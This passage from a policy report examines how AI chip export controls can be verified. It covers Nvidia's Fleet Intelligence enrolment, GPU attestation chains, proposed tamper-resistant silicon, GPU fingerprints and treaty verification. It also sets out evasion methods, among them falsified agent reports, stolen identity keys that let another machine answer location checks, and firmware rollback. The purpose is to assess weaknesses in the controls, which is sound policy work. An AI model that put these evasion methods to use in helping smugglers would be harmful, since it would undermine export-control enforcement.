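The Megaspeed case shows the value of such a comparison. If the company had enrolled only the 86,000 GPUs that Nvidia counted at its sites, a Fleet Intelligence dashboard would have shown a healthy fleet and omitted the rest of its reported imports.

Chips that enrol and later stop reporting are easier to notice, because the service records when each server last reported. Nvidia's *Get inventory report* also gives the date of first enrolment, which stays the same if the server enrols again, and the date of any removal. An operator who unenrolled 500 servers the week before an audit would therefore leave a record of it. The operator can also set the service to remove servers automatically after a period offline, but Nvidia logs these removals, and the servers still appear in inventory reports.

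### What silence proves

A chip that isn't reporting may be in China, or it may be in a repair shop. Nvidia lists retiring a machine and fixing login problems as ordinary reasons to unenrol it, and a firewall can block the agent's messages. Before version 1.4, a bug also stopped the agent from sending its first report on any GPU in a server if the management software could not detect one of them. An earlier bug gave GPUs in the GB200, a Blackwell product, duplicate serial numbers, which could have confused an audit that matched chips by number.

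A chip's silence is therefore stronger evidence of diversion when honest owners' chips rarely go silent. Suppose a provider buys 10,000 GPUs and diverts 100, which never report. If 2% of the other 9,900 are also silent in a given month, an investigator will find 298 silent chips, only about a third of them diverted. If only 0.2% of the chips that weren't diverted are silent, the investigator will find about 120, and five out of six will be diverted. These rates are illustrative, but checking the second list would clearly be a much better use of an inspector's time.

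While enrolment was voluntary, silence proved almost nothing. Most GPUs had never enrolled, whether their owners were honest or not.

### Enrolment as a condition of sale

A mandatory rule makes a chip's failure to report more informative because honest customers have a reason to keep their chips reporting. If the sales contract requires every GPU to enrol within, for example, 30 days of delivery, failing to enrol one breaches the contract wherever the chip is. Nvidia could then demand an explanation or a site visit without first showing that the chip had left the country.

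Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a regional hub in Malaysia. Rudometkin worried that the new licence rule would burden honest customers and risk "vilifying an entire region", but said the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to use it helped customers get approval. Neither Nvidia's announcement nor Martin's article says that BIS will give credit for using the tool.

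Nvidia's main penalty is to stop selling to the customer or report it to BIS. That should worry a cloud provider that needs new chips every year. A front company set up for a single large purchase has much less to lose, and it may have closed before the enrolment deadline. Nvidia could reduce this risk by delivering in smaller batches and releasing each one only after the previous batch had enrolled, though this would also slow deliveries to honest buyers.

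Enforcement would also require Nvidia to act against its own customers. At the hearing on 3 December, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether companies could be trusted with such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Nvidia sells the chips, runs the service and signs the reports. BIS could check Nvidia's work more easily if it received the enrolment data directly and held its own list of the chips sold.

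Chips sold before the rule are a harder problem because a new contract doesn't bind their owners. Nvidia could refuse further sales until a customer had enrolled its existing machines, but that would not affect owners who don't plan to buy again or who bought their chips from a reseller.

If there are penalties for not reporting, smugglers have more reason to send false reports. With Hopper and older chips, they might not need a GPU to do this. The agent's code is public, and its enrolment command has an option to continue even if the check for a supported GPU fails. A programmer could therefore try to make an ordinary server in Malaysia report the serial numbers of H100s running in Shenzhen, along with plausible temperatures. With Blackwell chips, smugglers would need fresh signatures from the diverted GPUs, and would have to keep each one in contact with Nvidia's service for as long as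 the contract required reports.

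## What a silicon root of trust adds to a software check

Fleet Intelligence runs as ordinary software, but its attestations depend on a secret and circuits built into the GPU at the factory. A careful location check therefore already relies on a silicon root of trust, even if people call it a software check. The choice is between using the security circuits in current chips, which Nvidia built mainly for confidential computing, and designing new ones to help enforce rules.

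### How a chip proves what it is running

Nvidia has published only outlines of this process. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed it for the H100 by intercepting messages between the driver and the GPU and comparing them with Nvidia's patents and papers.

The process depends on the secret identity key stored in each GPU's fuses, tiny circuit elements that can change state only once. According to Gu and colleagues, only one small security processor on the GPU can read it. The driver can request a signed report but never receives the key, so a smuggler cannot copy the key with software alone.

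When the power comes on, the security processor starts from its read-only code and checks its own firmware. In some systems, a separate security controller made by Microchip checks that firmware too.

The chip then measures its firmware by calculating a hash, a short number derived from the entire file. Changing a single character produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. This happens before the firmware runs, so altered firmware cannot change the result.

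A signature check determines whether a firmware file may run, and a measurement records which file did run. A regulator needs both because Nvidia has signed many versions of its firmware, including some with bugs that it later fixed.

Next, the GPU combines its fused secret with certain firmware measurements to produce a second pair of keys, the attestation keys. It produces the same pair every time unless any of the measured firmware changes. The GPU signs its reports with the private attestation key and certifies the new pair with its permanent identity key.

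Anyone can generate a pair of keys, so a signature means little unless the verifier knows whose key made it. The verifier learns this from certificates, which are signed statements that a public key belongs to a particular device or organisation. An H100 has a chain of five certificates, which runs from the attestation key through the chip's identity key up to Nvidia's root certificate. The GPU supplies the lowest two and the driver supplies the rest. Because the owner can replace the driver, the verifier ignores the root certificate it receives and uses its own copy. Otherwise, an owner could forge a root certificate in Nvidia's name and a full chain to match.

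For the final comparison, Nvidia publishes the approved measurements in signed files, one for each version of the firmware.

### One attestation from power-on to verdict

Suppose that a regulator wants to check an H100 in Kuala Lumpur, and the operator has just switched on the server.

1. The GPU checks and measures its firmware as it starts.
2. The GPU derives its attestation keys from its secret and the measurements.
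3. The regulator's server asks for the certificates and checks each signature up to its own copy of Nvidia's root certificate. It also asks an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of them.
4. The server sends a nonce. The GPU returns a signed report with the nonce, 64 measurement records and the versions of its firmware.
5. The server checks the signature and the nonce, downloads the approved values for those versions and compares them with the report.

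If everything matches, the chip passes. Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* confirms that the steps for one Blackwell GPU are the same as for Hopper. Intel's attestation service can check Nvidia GPUs as well as Intel processors, and Intel (2026) gives a sample verdict for two Blackwell GPUs. The verdict's main results are as follows.

| Check | Result | What it means |
|---|---|---|
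| Nonce | Matches | The GPU made this report for this request |
| Report signature | Verified | The holder of the attestation key signed the report |
| Certificates | Valid, not revoked | Nvidia vouches for the device |
| Measurements | Success | The firmware matches the approved values |
| Secure boot | On | The chip checked signatures as it started |
| Debugging | Disabled | Engineers' access to the chip's internals is off |

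Nothing in the verdict shows where the GPU is or what it is computing.

The sample also shows how much the system depends on Nvidia's upkeep. The certificates for the GPU itself expire in the year 9999, so they will last for the life of the chip. But the certificates behind the approved values expire in late 2027, and Nvidia will have to renew them for verifiers to keep checking these versions. By default, Intel's service also forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia for checking, and if Nvidia's service is down, Intel cannot issue a verdict. Intel offers a local verifier, but the verifier still gets the approved values and the revocation status from Nvidia.

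### What happens when a firmware file changes

If the operator edits one firmware file on the server's disk, the file's hash no longer matches the one that Nvidia signed, so the chip does not start it. The regulator then gets no report from the GPU and has to treat it like any other chip that does not report.

The measurement matters if the edited file gets past the signature check, for example because someone has stolen Nvidia's signing key. The report then contains a new hash that doesn't match the approved value, so the chip fails the check. If the file is one of those that shape the attestation keys, the GPU also ends up with a different key pair, which its old attestation certificate doesn't cover. This all assumes that the first-stage code works properly, because a flaw there could let an attacker falsify every later measurement.

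An operator could also install an old version of the firmware that has a known bug. Nvidia signed it, so the chip may accept it. The verifier looks up the approved values for whichever version the chip reports, so the old version could pass the check. To prevent this, the regulator would have to set a minimum version, or Nvidia would have to revoke the approved values for the old version.

A chip can fail attestation even if nobody has tampered with it. Hopper GPUs can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel by blowing fuses, which keeps the chip working but changes its measurements. Nvidia warned customers that drivers released before version 550.127.05 did not recognise the repair, so healthy GPUs could fail attestation. A regulator who treated every mismatch as tampering would have wrongly accused the owners of some repaired chips.

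The GPU's report also leaves out the driver, so a GPU with a modified driver could pass. The security company CENSUS tested an H100 on Google's cloud, and its *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) explains that the report covers the GPU's fuses and firmware, including firmware that the driver loads.

This matters little for a timed location check, because the driver can't sign a reply, but it matters much more for information the driver produces, such as how busy the GPU is. To cover the driver too, the operator can run it in a protected virtual machine whose contents the server's CPU attests. Intel recommends combining the CPU's attestation with the GPU's for confidential computing. But the operator has to set up the virtual machine, and the owner of a diverted chip has no reason to.

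### Security features in current GPUs

Hopper is the oldest generation with most of what a signed location check needs. Ampere chips also started from code in hardware, but according to the Linux kernel documentation, the driver had to manage several processors and stages of firmware. On Hopper and Blackwell, the driver needs only a single exchange with the dedicated security processor.

Some of the chips Nvidia designed for China also have these features. Nvidia lists confidential computing firmware for the H20 and H800, as well as the H100 and H200. Some legally purchased chips in China can therefore already sign reports with keys certified by an American company.

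Confidential mode also protects the GPU from its own host. Gu and colleagues wrote a program that tried to read each of about 4.2 million addresses through which the host can see the GPU's control settings. The share that returned a nonzero value fell from 7.94% with the mode off to 0.02%, or 1,042 addresses, with it on. The researchers could not tell what most of these were for because Nvidia does not document them, and called on the company to explain why the addresses remain visible. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the mode also disables the port engineers use for debugging.

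But the mode requires a server CPU with matching security features from Intel or AMD, so a location check that depended on it would exclude GPUs in other servers. Nvidia has begun to use attestation more widely. In a June 2026 conference talk, Nvidia engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) presented fleet monitoring as a new use for methods first developed for confidential computing.

Blackwell added encryption for data travelling between GPUs in confidential mode. The newest generation, Vera Rubin, extends protection to a whole rack of 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, and VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection among them. According to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, some of the networking chips, including the NVLink 6 switch that connects the GPUs, can also attest to their own state.

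The components in a rack have many separate identities, and Nertney and Gilson say that the industry still has to find good ways to bind the components together, so that an attacker can't substitute one for another or relay messages to one somewhere else. A regulator would face the same problem. A switch in Malaysia could prove its identity and location while the 72 GPUs that belong with it were in Shenzhen, so the attestation would also have to show that the switch and GPUs were in the same rack.

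AMD, Nvidia's main rival in data-centre GPUs, has similar features. AMD (2026) announced secure boot and encrypted links between GPUs for its MI400 series in July. Jon Peddie Research reports that the MI455X, a chip in that series, also has a silicon root of trust and supports SPDM, the standard protocol that Nvidia's chips use for attestation. A mandate could therefore require signed replies from both companies' new chips without waiting for either to design a root of trust from scratch.

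### What only new silicon could add

New firmware could probably improve how existing circuits identify a chip and sign replies, but it cannot add a sensor, protected memory or a faster circuit to a finished chip. The table compares what exists with what researchers have proposed.

| Feature | What current AI chips have | What is still a proposal for AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Key storage | A fused key that one processor can read | A key that disappears if someone opens the enclosure |
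| Tamper response | Locked debugging port in confidential mode | Sensors that trigger the erasure of keys |
| Location reply | Signing by general security circuits, with the host passing messages | A dedicated circuit with its own network connection |
| Usage counters | Performance counters that the user can reset | Counters that can only go up and that survive a power cut |
| Second party's key | An early method for installing another party's certificates | Firmware updates that need a second party's signature |

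#### Key storage and tamper response

A fused key remains in the chip even when the chip is unplugged in a laboratory. Gu and colleagues note that opening the package to probe the circuits is difficult and often destroys the chip. This would hinder smugglers, who would have to repeat the job on every GPU and leave each one working. But a national laboratory might need only a few successes to learn how the security works.

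O'Gara and colleagues describe a way to avoid storing the key. A physical unclonable function is a circuit that produces a number from tiny, random manufacturing differences in an object. If the object is the chip's protective enclosure, the chip can measure the enclosure each time it starts and use the result to unlock its secrets. Drilling a hole in the enclosure changes the measurement, so the chip can no longer recover the secrets, even if the attacker drills while the power is off.

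Alternatively, sensors can detect an attack and trigger an immediate response from the chip. The simplest response is to erase a key. But an attacker who doesn't need the key may still want the computing power, so the chip may also need to disable its processor, which is harder. O'Gara and colleagues discuss ways to do this, including blowing fuses that hold essential calibration data and igniting a thin layer of nanothermite to destroy the circuits.

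Always-on sensors need power even in a shipping container. O'Gara and colleagues suggest putting a battery inside the enclosure, with a capacitor that stores enough energy for a final response if the battery runs down. Each of these parts adds a way for the system to fail, and a cloud provider would not want to lose a rack of GPUs because a batch of batteries failed in a warehouse.

Banks and payment companies already use tamper-responsive devices, which erase their keys when someone opens them. Fitting tamper response around an AI chip is difficult because the chip produces a great deal of heat and exchanges huge amounts of data with neighbouring chips.

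#### A fast reply circuit

A dedicated circuit would sign location challenges faster and more predictably than current GPUs do. This would help most near restricted borders. It is probably the easiest feature in the table to build, since companies such as Rambus already make similar security processors.

#### Protected usage counters

Verifying an agreement that limited AI training might require information about what a chip has been doing, which a location check doesn't need. Chips already count some of their own activity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists counters on the H100 for arithmetic operations, memory use and traffic between GPUs. Nvidia provides them to help programmers find out why their software is slow.

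Performance counters are poor evidence against a dishonest owner. O'Gara and colleagues note that users can control and reset them, and Ansari rates adapting them as the weakest of three approaches to measuring use. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that full confidential mode, which protects the GPU best, turns the counters off because someone could use the figures to infer what a tenant was computing. A regulator would need a counter that the chip's security processor could read and sign but that neither the owner nor a spy could see or change.

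Such a counter must also keep its total when the power is cut. Flash memory keeps its contents without power, but it is slow and wears out with use, so a chip can't save a new total after every operation. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving it about once an hour, or some 44,000 times over five years. With hourly saves alone, an owner could repeatedly cut the power after 59 minutes, erasing almost an hour of work from the record each time. The chip therefore also needs a capacitor that holds enough energy to save the latest total as the power fails.

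The counting circuits themselves might take up little space. Ansari describes a design by the researcher James Petrie that spreads 10,000 small security blocks across a chip. Each block allows a set amount of computation and then needs a new licence. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would add 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Another design does the counting in a separate processor inside a sealed enclosure, which would be easier to protect but might slow the chip down.

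In April 2026 Ansari classed on-chip metering as technically plausible but without working prototypes. The metering blocks would need few transistors but still take substantial engineering. Their designers would also have to show that no useful computation could avoid the blocks and that the blocks would never stop an honest customer's work by mistake.

#### Room for a second party's key

Nvidia certifies the identity of its current GPUs, signs their firmware and publishes the approved measurements. A rival state would want a way to check or limit that control.

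The closest work in progress is a specification that lets data-centre operators and their tenants install their own identity certificates on a device. CHIPS Alliance (2026), an industry group for open chip designs, described it in the programme for an October conference. The device generates a new key pair and proves that it belongs to the hardware the manufacturer certified. The operator or tenant can then recognise the device without consulting the manufacturer each time. Early adopters can use the method through custom messages, and its developers expect it to become part of the SPDM standard.

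This gives a second party its own way to identify a chip, but no control over the chip's firmware. The second party still needs the manufacturer's first certificate to enrol the device.

O'Gara and colleagues propose chips that reject an update unless several countries have approved it. The rule would have to be part of the silicon root of trust, because if it were only in firmware that Nvidia alone could sign, Nvidia could publish a version without it. With two parties, the first-stage code would need to know both public keys and require both signatures before starting anything. Urgent security fixes would then wait for the slower of the two parties, and either could block them.

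### OpenTitan and Caliptra

A regulator that wanted new security features could start from an existing root of trust, such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, whose designs anyone can inspect and use. Ansari notes that Petrie and colleagues have recommended both as a starting point for the separate processor that would count or limit an AI chip's work.

The British non-profit lowRISC leads the OpenTitan project, and Google is one of the partners. ABI Research's *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* links OpenTitan to Titan, the security chip Google uses in its own servers. Caliptra, founded by AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, is a circuit block that designers can build into a larger chip, such as a CPU, GPU or storage drive controller. Anyone can contribute to Caliptra, but according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), a committee from the four founding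 companies settles major technical questions by a three-quarters vote.

The first version of Caliptra could identify a device and measure its firmware. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025) describes the later version as a complete security subsystem that also manages keys for stored data and supports cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. In a breakdown by Microsoft (2025), the new engine for this cryptography is about six times the size of the vault that holds the keys.

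#### Adoption in AI accelerators

As of late 2026, there is no clear public confirmation that a leading AI accelerator ships with either OpenTitan or Caliptra. *CHIPS Alliance 2025* (Mains, 2026) reports widespread adoption of Caliptra in cloud processors, memory and storage devices, but doesn't name an AI accelerator. Nvidia and AMD helped found the project, and Nvidia staff were due to speak about it at the October conference, but that doesn't show either company has put it in a GPU. AMD's announcement of the MI400 series does not mention Caliptra, and Jon Peddie Research does not name the design behind the MI455X's root of trust.

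Buyers may also find it hard to tell how closely a product follows the published design. In *Our Vision and Priorities for 2026*, CHIPS Alliance was still exploring a certification programme for Caliptra. OpenPRoT, a related project to write open firmware for roots of trust, was at the planning stage.

#### What an outsider can check

Outsiders know little about Nvidia's design. Gu and colleagues could not determine for certain which of the H100's processors produces the attestation report. Nvidia engineers said in a talk that the main security processor does, but the company's patents describe a different processor doing it. Gu and colleagues concluded that the difference did not matter for confidential computing, since both processors are inside the part of the chip that users must trust anyway. But a foreign government deciding whether to trust that part would want to know which processor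 produces the report.

With an open design, the same government could start by reading the circuits to look for a hidden way to read the key or a command that skips the signature check. In 2023 Microsoft hired the security company NCC Group to examine an early version of Caliptra, and NCC Group published the assessment in its *Public Report* (2023). Other experts can examine later versions without Microsoft's permission. They can also run the project's tests, which lowRISC, Google and Microsoft have been extending for version 2.2 with open tools.

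Open firmware makes attestation more informative as well. When an H100 reports a hash that matches Nvidia's list, the verifier learns that the chip is running a file Nvidia approved, but not what that file does. If the source code is public and always compiles to the same file, an outsider can read the code, build the firmware and calculate the hash. A matching report then shows that the chip is running code the outsider has read.

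This works only for the parts that are open. A GPU could have a Caliptra block with entirely public code, next to billions of transistors and several other processors that only Nvidia had examined. An outsider would have to check how the block connects to the rest of the chip, because a valid signature proves little if the closed circuits can send the block false measurements.

The published files also don't let anyone confirm that a factory built the same circuits. The factory might have made a mistake or added something. If a machine outside the chip generated its key, a copy of that key might still exist elsewhere, which is why O'Gara and colleagues recommend that the chip generate its own. To check the circuits, a government would have to take sample chips apart and compare them with the design, or watch the factory make them.

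## How software and silicon controls fail, and which failures can be repaired

Nvidia and Intel have both sold chips with security controls that later failed. Some of these breaks work only on a machine in the attacker's possession, while others extend to every chip of the same model. The manufacturer could repair some of the flaws with an update, but others will last as long as the chips do.

### The limit on cryptocurrency mining

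In February 2021 Nvidia began selling the GeForce RTX 3060, a graphics card that ran at about half speed when it mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners were buying up graphics cards, and Nvidia wanted to leave more for gamers. The limit relied heavily on the driver. According to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked*, Nvidia said that a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware would stop users from removing the limit.

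A month later, Nvidia accidentally removed much of the limit by giving developers and Windows testers a driver that lacked part of the limiting code (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*). The cards accepted the driver because it carried Nvidia's genuine signature. Nvidia withdrew it, but copies were already circulating and had no expiry date.

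Nvidia put a revised limiter into new cards that summer and a third version into two models in 2022. NiceHash, which makes mining software, soon found ways around these too. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* reports that NiceHash's program reached 70% of full mining speed in August 2021 and 100% on most cards in May 2022. Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* reports that the program reached 90% on the two models with the third version shortly afterwards.

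Miners only had to install a program, not open a card or steal Nvidia's signing key, so one company's success spread to almost every affected card. They had good reason to install it, since Smith estimated that an unlocked RTX 3060 could earn about $5 a day.

The limiter did delay miners. NiceHash took until May 2022 to remove the second version completely, and by then interest in mining was fading. A delay of that length can be enough to outlast a temporary shortage, but the export controls on AI chips have already lasted more than four years.

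A location check would be easier to repair than the mining limiter. Publishing a better version of a control that restricts what a chip can do achieves little unless owners have a reason to install it. A miner with a working old driver never had to install a new one, because the card didn't need Nvidia's approval to keep mining. With a location check, a landmark server can refuse replies from chips with outdated firmware. If the owner ignores the update, the chip fails the check, which gives investigators a lead.

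Software that reports how busy a GPU is has a more basic weakness, since the owner can falsify the GPU's activity counters. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) tests an alternative. A server sends the GPU a demanding task and times the answer, which tends to take longer if the GPU is busy with other work. This needs no trusted hardware, but the researchers call the results indicators of use, not proof. Some of the tasks also use a lot of power.

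### A mistake in permanent boot code

In April 2018 researchers disclosed a flaw in the read-only start-up code of Nvidia's Tegra, a processor for mobile devices. The flaw let someone with physical access bypass secure boot and run unapproved code. One of the researchers, Temkin, demonstrated this by running Linux on a Nintendo Switch games console.

Temkin said in a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2018) that Nvidia could make small corrections to the code in the factory but not after a device had left it. The flaw affected some Tegra processors released before 2016, according to NIST's *CVE-2018-6242 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of security flaws. It had therefore been in customers' devices for more than two years before the public learned of it.

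Companies that had built the chip into their own products could sometimes work around the flaw. Cisco (2018) released an update that permanently disabled the start-up mode containing it. The faulty code remained in the chip, but nobody could reach it on an updated device. The fix depended on customers installing the update to keep attackers out. A smuggler would be the attacker, so would have no reason to install it.

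A later Tegra chip, the X2, also has a flaw in its boot code. Red Hot Cyber reports that a researcher found the flaw in the Magic Leap One, an augmented-reality headset, and that Nvidia cannot fix it with an update.

Neither flaw affected a data-centre GPU. But a similar mistake in the H100's first-stage code would affect every H100 made with that code, and could let altered firmware report the approved measurements. Nvidia could fix the code in later chips, but a regulator could no longer rely on attestations from those already sold. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states relying on built-in security features may have to replace insecure chips. That would be extremely expensive for a fleet of any size, so a regulator enforcing export controls would probably have to fall back on inspections.

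Short first-stage code reduces the chance of such a mistake, because there is less to get wrong and more time to check each line. But Nvidia has published few details of its design, as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) notes, so outsiders might find an error only after the company has sold the chip for years.

### Attestation keys taken from server processors

An attacker can extract the secret from a root of trust even when it runs its code correctly. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report that they extracted attestation keys from Intel server processors that still had Intel's fully trusted status. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier research had put a similar set-up at about $170,000. They also extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on an AMD Zen 5 server processor.

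Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the company's response to the research, lists the fourth and fifth Xeon generations and the Xeon 6 among the processors at risk. Two other attacks had already affected the third Xeon generation.

The researchers could use a stolen Intel key to present a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own, without extracting a key from an Nvidia GPU. According to SecurityWeek, an attacker could then run AI workloads without the protections that the attestation is meant to guarantee.

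A location reply signed by the GPU itself would still be good evidence, because the GPU's key remained secret. The attack does more damage to evidence of how the GPU is used. An owner with a stolen CPU key could forge the CPU attestation used to verify the driver, run a modified driver and report whatever activity they liked.

Part of the problem is that Nvidia and Intel defend against different attackers. Nvidia wants its confidential computing to withstand basic physical attacks, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur, but Intel says physical attacks like TEE.fail are out of scope for its processors. This leaves a gap when the attacker controls the building, as with a smuggled server.

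Intel has indicated that an update cannot correct the underlying weakness in current processors, so Chuang and colleagues expect attacks of this kind to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Some services that relied on these processors now check that a machine is in a secure cloud data centre, or accept only particular CPUs known to be in safe places. A location check can't use this remedy because it has to trust the chip's secret key before it can establish where the chip is.

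### Why one stolen key lets another machine answer

A valid signature shows that the signer had the private key, but not that the key was still inside the GPU. Suppose a company extracts the identity key from an H100 registered in Kuala Lumpur, copies the key to an ordinary computer there, and ships the GPU to Shenzhen. When the landmark server in Singapore sends a challenge, the computer signs it and replies within 8 ms with the firmware measurements the regulator expects. The landmark correctly calculates that the reply came from near Singapore, but the GPU did not send it.

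How long this deception could last depends on whether the company stole the permanent identity key or only the attestation key that the GPU derives when it starts. If the company has only the attestation key, Nvidia can publish new firmware that makes the GPU derive a different one. The regulator can then stop accepting the old key, and the company has to repeat the extraction. But no update can change the identity key, and someone who has it can certify new attestation keys for as long as verifiers trust it.

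Each GPU has its own identity key, so a stolen key should compromise only one chip. This works only if the verifier checks which chip's key signed the report. A confidential cloud customer mainly needs to know that the processor is genuine, and any genuine processor will do. Chuang and colleagues could therefore use a key from one Intel processor to sign forged reports on any other CPU.

A stricter regulator could keep a list that matches each key to one chip and one site. A stolen key could then be used only in place of the GPU it came from, and the regulator would notice if it were used for two. A smuggler would therefore have to extract a separate key for every diverted GPU. The extraction equipment is reusable, so the main costs would be labour and broken chips.

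To make such a list possible, CSET recommends that a single organisation be responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, even if the chip changes hands several times. The organisation could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties.

### What revocation and inspection recover

If Nvidia learns that someone has stolen a GPU's key, it can revoke the key's certificate. Verifiers that check for revocation will then reject replies signed with the key, and the GPU will appear on the regulator's list of chips that aren't reporting. This makes the list accurate again but doesn't recover the GPU, which can go on training models in Shenzhen.

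Nvidia can't give the GPU a new identity key either, since the old one is fused into the chip. This could hurt an honest company that buys the GPU second-hand, because it would need some other way to prove where the GPU was.

Someone also has to discover the theft. A smuggler with a working copy of a key would try to keep it secret, and the signed replies would look normal. If researchers showed that a cheap method of stealing keys worked on every GPU of one generation, Nvidia could revoke the whole generation as a precaution. But every honest owner of those GPUs would then fail the check too, and the regulator would have too many leads to follow up.

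A physical inspection can uncover the theft of a key that nobody has reported stolen. For example, an inspector could ask the operator to switch off a particular GPU and see whether replies in its name stop. If they continue, another machine has the key.

The inspector can test a random sample of GPUs instead of every one. If 5% of the GPUs registered at a large data centre are really elsewhere, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of those. If only 1% are elsewhere, the inspector needs a sample of about 300 for the same chance. These figures hardly change with the size of the data centre, but they depend on the inspector choosing the sample and the operator having no time to bring in replacements.

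Inspections therefore work best as a check on the keys, which reduce the number of inspections needed. A stolen key helps a smuggler only until an inspector selects that GPU for testing, and finding one stand-in for a GPU would justify testing the rest of the building. Against a state, this method works only if the state admits inspectors and lets them choose what to test.

### Identifying a GPU by its physical fingerprint

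Tee and Happel proposed their 2026 fingerprint as a substitute for the key stored in an Nvidia GPU. They argue that someone with advanced laboratory equipment might be able to extract the key, but they don't report that anyone has done so.

Under the proposal, the manufacturer or regulator runs the fingerprint program on each GPU with many random numbers (seeds) before the chip is sold, and records the results. After the sale, a server sends the GPU one of those seeds and compares the new result with the record. The server uses each seed only once so the owner can't reuse an old answer.

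Tee and Happel ran the program ten times with each of two seeds on each of 24 rented H200s, for a total of 480 runs. For each GPU and seed, they used eight runs as the record and tried to identify the GPU from the other two. As described earlier, accuracy was 98.8% from one run and 100% from the better of two.

The sample was too small for the perfect score to rule out errors. The score's 95% confidence interval starts at 98.5%, so the true error rate could be as high as 1.5%, or 150 mistakes in each round of checks on 10,000 GPUs. A larger fleet is also more likely to contain GPUs with similar fingerprints, and Tee and Happel expect to need more measurements per chip to tell them apart.

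Weekly checks for five years would use about 260 seeds. With eight recorded runs per seed and 2.9 seconds per run, registering each GPU at the factory would take about an hour and 40 minutes. GPUs already in use would need a different arrangement, since someone would have to make sure that the right chip was answering when its fingerprint was recorded.

Tee and Happel have not yet shown that a GPU's fingerprint stays the same after years of use, transport, restarts or changes in temperature. Alpay and Alpay found some encouraging evidence when they measured how long the parts of an RTX 5090 took to reach its memory. The pattern barely changed during six hours at full load, but that is a small part of a GPU's working life, and they tested a different type of fingerprint.

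Alpay and Alpay also told the RTX 5090 apart from an RTX PRO 6000 with 100% accuracy. But these products have different numbers of processing units, which makes them easier to distinguish than two GPUs of the same model. For that harder task, they rely on earlier research by others. They acknowledge that their method is not tamper-proof, since the owner can cut the power or refuse to run the test.

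A fingerprint also has to be hard to imitate. An owner who could simulate a GPU accurately and quickly enough would no longer need the GPU to answer, and the same method might work for every chip of that model. Tee and Happel suggest developing many fingerprint programs so that a regulator can switch to a new one if someone defeats the old one. This would be an advantage over a fused key, which nobody can replace. But the regulator would have to record each GPU's answers to the new program in advance and keep the program secret until the switch.

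### The layers against a smuggler and a state

A control built deeper into the chip is harder for the owner to defeat but also harder for the manufacturer to repair. The greatest danger to an export-control check is a bypass that someone else develops once and smugglers can then download.

A state can pay for the original research itself. It may also have influence over a supplier, which is one reason Baker and colleagues say on-chip verification faces severe security challenges. They expect owners to be able to get around it until it has had substantial further research and testing.

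The table compares the layers. The entries for state attackers are judgements about what a well-funded laboratory could probably do, because the public cases come from academics, hobbyists and companies.

| Layer | Smuggler who owns the chip | State with a national laboratory | Does one success spread to other chips? | Can the manufacturer repair it after sale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host software and driver | Can alter or remove it | Can alter or remove it | Yes, as a download | Yes, but the owner can refuse the update |
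| Signed firmware | Cannot edit it, but may be able to run an old or mistakenly signed version | Could search for flaws or try to steal the signing key | Yes, to every chip that accepts the same file | Usually, if verifiers reject old versions |
| Identity key in the chip | Would have to extract it from each GPU | Could probably extract some keys | No, if verifiers match each key to one chip | It can revoke the key but not replace it |
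| First-stage code and circuits | Needs a flaw that someone else has found | Could spend years looking for a flaw | Yes, to every chip with the same design | No, only in new production |
| Physical fingerprint (proposed) | Would have to imitate the GPU quickly enough | Might learn to simulate the GPU | Possibly, if the simulation works for the whole model | Partly, by switching to another recorded fingerprint |

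## What rival states would need from the silicon

An export-control agency can act on imperfect evidence. If a GPU in Malaysia stops responding to location checks, the Bureau of Industry and Security can send an inspector or refuse the owner's next licence without having to convince the smuggler of anything. Under a treaty between rivals, each government has to decide whether to keep limiting its own AI programme based on evidence from the other, which may be cheating.

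Suppose the United States and China agree to test every frontier model for the help it could give to someone building weapons of mass destruction, and to deploy it widely only if the risk is manageable. China then has to check data centres in Virginia, and the United States has to check data centres in Guizhou. Baker and colleagues break down what each side must establish into four claims:

1. The other side trained and used its models as it declared.
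2. The declared models meet the agreed rules.
3. The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. The other side has no hidden data centres or large, scattered collections of AI chips.

A location check helps only with the fourth claim, and only for chips that the verifying state already knows about.

Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to work that would occupy thousands of high-end chips for several months. A treaty covering work on that scale could still function if smugglers took 50 GPUs, a large number for a smuggling operation, but not if a single exploit worked on every chip in a country.

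The inspected state also has to be sure that nothing else leaks. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, so rivals might agree to disclose where their data centres are. Model weights and training code are more sensitive, because a rival that obtained them could use them directly.

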